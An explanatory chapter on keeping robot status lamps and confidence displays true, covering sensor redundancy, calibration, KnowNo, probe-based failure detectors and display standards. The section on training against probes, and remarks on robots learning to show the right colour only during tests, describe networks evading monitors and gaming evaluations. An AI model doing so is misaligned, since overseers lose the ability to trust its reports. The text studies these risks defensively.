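Suppose a lamp turns red if either of two sensors detects a jam, and each sensor misses 1% of jams. If their misses are independent, the lamp will miss only 0.01% of jams. But if dust stops both sensors from detecting a further 0.2%, the lamp will miss about 0.21%, which is 21 times as many, nearly all because of dust. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as one that measures the current in the gripper's motor, would help more than adding a third identical one. Every extra sensor also adds false alarms.

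A software-controlled lamp can keep showing an old state after the program crashes. Engineers can prevent this by having the program send the lamp's controller a message at regular intervals, and having the controller switch to a warning if the messages stop. The green light should also need power and a recent message to stay on, so that people can treat a dark lamp as a warning too.

The designer has to choose how long the controller waits before it warns. Suppose the program sends two messages a second and the network loses 1% of them at random. A controller that warns after one missing message will give about 70 false warnings an hour. If it waits for three missing messages in a row, it will give about one every 140 hours, but the lamp may be out of date for a second and a half. Neither setting helps if the program keeps sending messages that are wrong.

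### Keeping the lamp out of training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Goodhart's law as the idea that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers should therefore avoid rewarding or penalising a robot for what its lamp shows or what its written plan contains. This isn't enough if the learning system controls the lamp and loses reward whenever a supervisor pauses the robot. It is safer to have the lamp set by a separate program that training doesn't change.

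Some robots have to decide for themselves when to call for help, and their rewards need to be set so that they call only when they need it. In the earlier example of a robot with a poor grip, showing green earned 0.70 on average, while showing red earned only 0.60 because the pause took time. If the company stopped counting that time, red would earn 1, and a robot in trouble would learn to show it. But a healthy robot earns only 0.99 for showing green, so it would also learn to show red and would call the supervisor to every job. If red earned 0.9 instead, only the robot in trouble would learn to show it.

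Even when a robot has no incentive to give a false display, a lamp controlled by a number inside its network can drift from the state it is meant to report. The company should therefore recheck any such lamp each time it retrains the robot.

### Causing faults on purpose

The test for tracking covers the most causes of a false display. A technician could unplug a wheel sensor, block the robot's path or give it a cup that is too heavy, then vary things that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the cup. This can reveal a false display whether the cause is a loose wire, a coding error or something the robot learned.

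Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 correct results. A single robot tested every morning would need most of a year to produce them, while a fleet of 100 would need three days. However, the fleet's record covers only faults that all the robots share, such as a mistake in their software. If a wire comes loose in one robot just after its morning test, its lamp may be wrong all day.

Technicians also can't safely cause every fault, such as a loss of balance beside a person, so they have to test some in simulation or by feeding recorded sensor data to the software. The tests need to vary. If they always look alike and the robot trains on runs that include them, it could learn to show the right colour only during tests.

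### When a display says 90%

Confidence displays need a different kind of test, because one failure doesn't prove that "90%" was wrong. The tester has to collect many cases where the display showed the same figure and count how often the robot was right.

Suppose a display says 90% on 200 occasions and the robot is right on 150 of them. A calibrated display would have been right about 180 times, and chance would seldom change that by more than about eight or nine. The robot was right 75% of the time, so the display overstated its reliability by 15 percentage points. (With 200 occasions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 81%.)

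The simplest fix is to show 75% whenever the software calculates 90% and to correct the other figures in the same way. The engineer should then check the corrected display on new jobs, because a correction can fit chance features of the old ones.

Even a calibrated display can mislead people about the job in front of them. Suppose the robot did half of those 200 jobs in a bright aisle, where it was always right, and half in a dim one, where it was right half the time. The corrected display would show 75% in both aisles, which is right on average, but workers would trust the robot too much in the dim aisle and too little in the bright one. A display that always showed the robot's overall success rate would be perfectly calibrated but would never help anyone decide when to take over. Testers therefore need to check calibration separately for each condition that matters, which takes far more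 data.

### A robot that asks which bowl

A robot can also use its confidence to decide when to ask a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called KnowNo for robots that plan with a language model. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns each option a confidence score. These scores may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep.

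The developers collect scenarios in which they know the correct option, and Ren and colleagues used 400. For each scenario they calculate a score:

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct option

A high score means the model assigned the right answer low confidence. Suppose the developers want the robot to keep the correct option at least 85% of the time. They rank the 400 scores from lowest to highest and take the 341st (85% of 401, rounded up). If that score is 0.8, the robot will keep every option to which the model assigns a confidence of at least 0.2.

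If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain as options and the robot asks which one to use. If the model gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead without asking.

The method works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so its score has at least an 85% chance of being among the lowest 341. In general, for a chosen error rate ε,

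P(the correct option survives) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence figures are poor, though the robot will then ask for help more often. The guaranteed rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold until the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets that developers might collect. For plans with several steps, they use the lowest confidence at any step, which extends the guarantee to the whole plan. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than other methods.

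Ren and colleagues make three assumptions to turn this into a guarantee that the robot completes its task: new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, the person picks the correct option when it is on the list, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a robot that was calibrated in tidy kitchens and works in a cluttered one. In any kitchen, the task can also fail if a tired owner wrongly answers "the metal one."

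A robot can also meet the 85% guarantee and be right less than 85% of the time when it acts without asking. Suppose that in 100 scenarios it asks 60 times, always with the correct option on the list, and acts alone 40 times. It could be wrong in 15 of those 40 and still meet the guarantee, because the correct option survived in 85 of the 100. A display that showed "85% sure" whenever the robot acted alone would then be wrong, since the robot would be right in only 62.5% of those cases.

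### Reading failure from inside the network

KnowNo needs a short list of options, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) produces continuous movements. Researchers have since applied conformal prediction to detectors that estimate, moment by moment, whether such a robot is about to fail. Many of these detectors are probes, small models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. The simplest kind, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, multiplies the activations h by a set of learned weights W and adds a constant b:

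estimate = g(W·h + b)

Here g is a simple function, such as one that turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A probe uses the network's own numbers, unlike the TRUST monitor described earlier, which judged a robot's text from outside.

*SAFE* (2025) introduced a widely used failure detector of this kind. The researchers ran VLAs on many tasks, saved their activations and labelled each run as a success or a failure. In one version, a small network scores each moment of a run between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. Training pushes the total up for failed runs and down for successful ones. A conformal method then uses successful runs to set a threshold, so that no more than a chosen share of future successes should trigger a false alarm.

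To test SAFE on a real robot arm, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. They kept three tasks out of training and repeated the experiment with different sets of three. They measured how often a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where guessing would give 50%. SAFE reached 87% on tasks it had trained on but only 64% on unseen tasks. In simulation the drop was smaller, from 81% to 78%.

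A failure detector can look better in simulated tests than it is. In one simulator, a run ended when the robot succeeded or time ran out, so failed runs were always the longest. A detector that only counted seconds would have separated them perfectly from successful runs. SAFE avoided this problem by scoring all runs of a task after the same elapsed time.

The limit on false alarms was less reliable on unseen tasks. It roughly held in two of the five test settings, but false alarms exceeded it in the other three. The guarantee assumes that calibration runs and new runs come from the same distribution, and a new task breaks that assumption.

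### Newer detectors

Labelled failures are hard to collect, and some newer detectors don't need them. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's activations with those from its training data to detect unfamiliar situations. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe only on successful runs to estimate how much of the task remains. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the normal schedule. For example, if a task normally takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10, so an estimate of 80% remaining means the robot is well behind.

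On a real arm, this progress probe scored 0.81 at separating good moments from bad ones in tasks left out of its training, compared with 0.60 for the better version of SAFE. Guessing would score 0.5. The test had only 20 runs per task, and some results look erratic. For pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 when its training had included the task and 0.84 when it hadn't. In simulation, SAFE did slightly better on the same measure (0.87 against 0.79), so it isn't clear which detector is better in general.

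A progress probe also can't detect every kind of failure, because a robot that confidently puts the wrong bottle in the bin may still be on schedule.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data to prepare it for changed conditions. This improved its results on two real-robot models. However, on one of them its F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, still averaged only 0.54 across its threshold settings. Failures were so common in that test that a warning lamp lit on every run would have scored 0.73, so a high F1 score does not by itself show that a lamp can distinguish failure from success.

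A limit on false alarms has the opposite weakness, because a lamp that never lights always meets it. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore set both a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures detected before they happen for their detector, VLA-TuG. Their calibration method either finds a threshold that should meet both targets or reports that there isn't one.

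The method gave no threshold in four to seven of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target. The thresholds it did give met both targets every time on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, they kept false alarms within the limit in 40–86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for older calibration methods. Giving no threshold is useful because the manufacturer learns before selling the robot that its failure lamp can't meet the required standard.

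VLA-TuG still misses many failures on unfamiliar tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues score detectors by the share of failures they catch in time, averaged over settings that give false alarms on up to 40% of successful runs. Random alarms would score about 20 out of 100. On simulated tasks that needed an entirely new skill, VLA-TuG scored 39 and the better version of SAFE scored 30. On unseen tasks with a real robot, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and SAFE 25.1, so neither gave early warnings much better than chance.

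VLA-TuG also estimates what kind of failure is coming, such as a missed grasp or a misplaced object, which could help a worker decide what to do. Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that was about to miss a mushroom. After the detector paused the robot, it moved its wrist camera towards the mushroom and the grasp succeeded. This is promising, but they leave a systematic test of such corrections to future work.

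### Information the robot doesn't use

A probe can read something accurately from a network even if it has no influence on what the robot does. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested this by changing the object named in a robot's instruction while keeping the scene the same. For example, they asked for the BBQ sauce in a scene where the robot had always learned to pick up the tomato sauce. Probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly from the activations of two VLAs, π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7. The robots mostly went for the old one:

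| Model and setting | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| π₀.₅, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

If an engineer had connected such a probe to a screen, the screen would have shown "BBQ sauce" while the arm reached for the tomato sauce. The probe's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because Jiang and colleagues applied it to the part of the network that represents the words of the instruction. A correct reading shows that the robot has registered the request, but a bystander wants to know what the robot will do.

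A network can carry such information without needing it for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which probes accurately extracted these unneeded properties. Some of a probe's accuracy may also come from the probe's own learning rather than from the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a check in which researchers give a probe arbitrary labels that it can get right only by memorising them. If it does well, its high accuracy on the real labels may come from memorisation too.

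To find out whether a robot uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it inside the network and watch what the robot does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) applies this standard to VLAs. It counts an internal feature as a mechanism only if injecting it changes behaviour in the expected way. For the sauce display, a researcher would replace the internal representation of "BBQ sauce" with "tomato sauce" and see whether the arm changed direction. Researchers test written plans the same way, by overwriting them.

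A failure lamp only has to predict failures, which is a less demanding test. It may work well even if the activations it reads don't cause the failures, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. But such predictions can become unreliable when conditions change, which may be one reason detectors do worse on unseen tasks.

### What happens if training penalises the probe?

A developer with a good failure probe may be tempted to train the robot to keep the probe's reading low. This could make the robot fail less, but the network could also learn to fail without raising the reading.

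Suppose a slipping grip raises two numbers in the network, a and b. The failure lamp depends on a probe that reads a, while the arm's movements depend on b. If training penalises high values of a, the network can learn to keep a near zero without changing b or the movements. The lamp would then stay off even though the grip slips as often as before.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments with language models, training against a lie detector made the models either honest or better at evading the detector, depending on the training set-up. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) summarises this work and also cites evidence that models can learn to disguise their activations from monitors. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines whether an unwanted property remains detectable after such training. It compares single probes with groups of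 probes, and fixed probes with ones that the trainers keep updating.

Robot developers can avoid most of this risk by using the probe to monitor the robot and never to train it. They should also watch for cases where the probe affects training indirectly, because its alarm pauses the robot and each pause lowers the robot's reward. After any retraining, developers need to collect new failures, test the old probe on them and train a new one if necessary.

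### Do the rules require displays to be true?

Many rules require a machine to display something, but few require anyone to test whether the display matches the machine's state. The most directly relevant standard is IEEE 7001, from an international engineering association. It describes "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems, with separate levels for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers (IEEE, 2021). The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that the standard applies to care robots and automated vehicles as well as to software such as chatbots.

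IEEE 7001's requirements cover the features that make a system transparent and how a developer can demonstrate them. IEEE says the standard doesn't advise designers on how to build those features, so they can choose between a wired lamp and one set by software. A green lamp on a healthy robot would prove little. A better demonstration would be for an inspector to unplug a sensor and see the lamp turn red. Companies aren't legally bound to follow the standard unless a law or contract requires it.

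Safety standards for industrial robots have required displays for years. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, which ISO replaced in 2025, required a robot's controls to indicate states such as power on, automatic operation and a detected fault. Its strictest reliability requirements applied to safety functions, such as stopping when someone enters a cell, not to ordinary status lamps. Because the standard refers to a *detected* fault, a lamp can also comply when the robot has missed a fault.

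The European Union's Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces in January 2027, requires that operators be able to check at any time that a machine's warning devices work. A button that lights every lamp would show that the bulbs work, but not that the right lamp would light in a real fault.

Rules for automated cars cover displays both outside and inside the vehicle. SAE J3134, a voluntary recommendation from 2019, describes blue-green lamps that show other road users that a car is driving itself. In December 2023, California and Nevada gave Mercedes-Benz permission to use turquoise lamps of this kind. The lamps show only which mode the car is in, so pedestrians can't tell from them whether the car has detected someone or will stop.

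UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires an in-car display of the system's status and a visible signal for any failure that affects its operation. It also allows approval authorities to simulate a fault in a component and check how the system reacts. Of these rules, it comes closest to requiring a true display, because an authority can cause a failure and see whether the warning appears. However, the warning is for the driver, and people on the pavement can't see it.

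China's newest proposals are mainly about whether people know that a robot is a robot. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan to draft a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. According to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), humanoids would have to indicate continuously that they are robots while switched on, have a one-touch control for turning off their emotional mode, and avoid encouraging users to depend on them emotionally. None of the requirements Xinhua lists covers faults, confidence or remote operators.

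Guidelines that China's science ministry issued two days earlier have a similar focus. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), they call for prominent markers showing that a machine is a robot and for ways for a person to step in and take control. The summary doesn't mention a signal to show that someone has taken control.

A notice that says "I am a robot" is always true, so it doesn't show what state the robot is in. If a humanoid has a remote operator, the notice could mislead a guest into assuming that no person is watching. The ministry's plan includes eight other mandatory standards, and *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists data recording among their subjects. If that standard required robots to log what their lamps showed, any faults, and when an operator was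 connected, inspectors could count how often the lamps didn't match the robot's recorded state.
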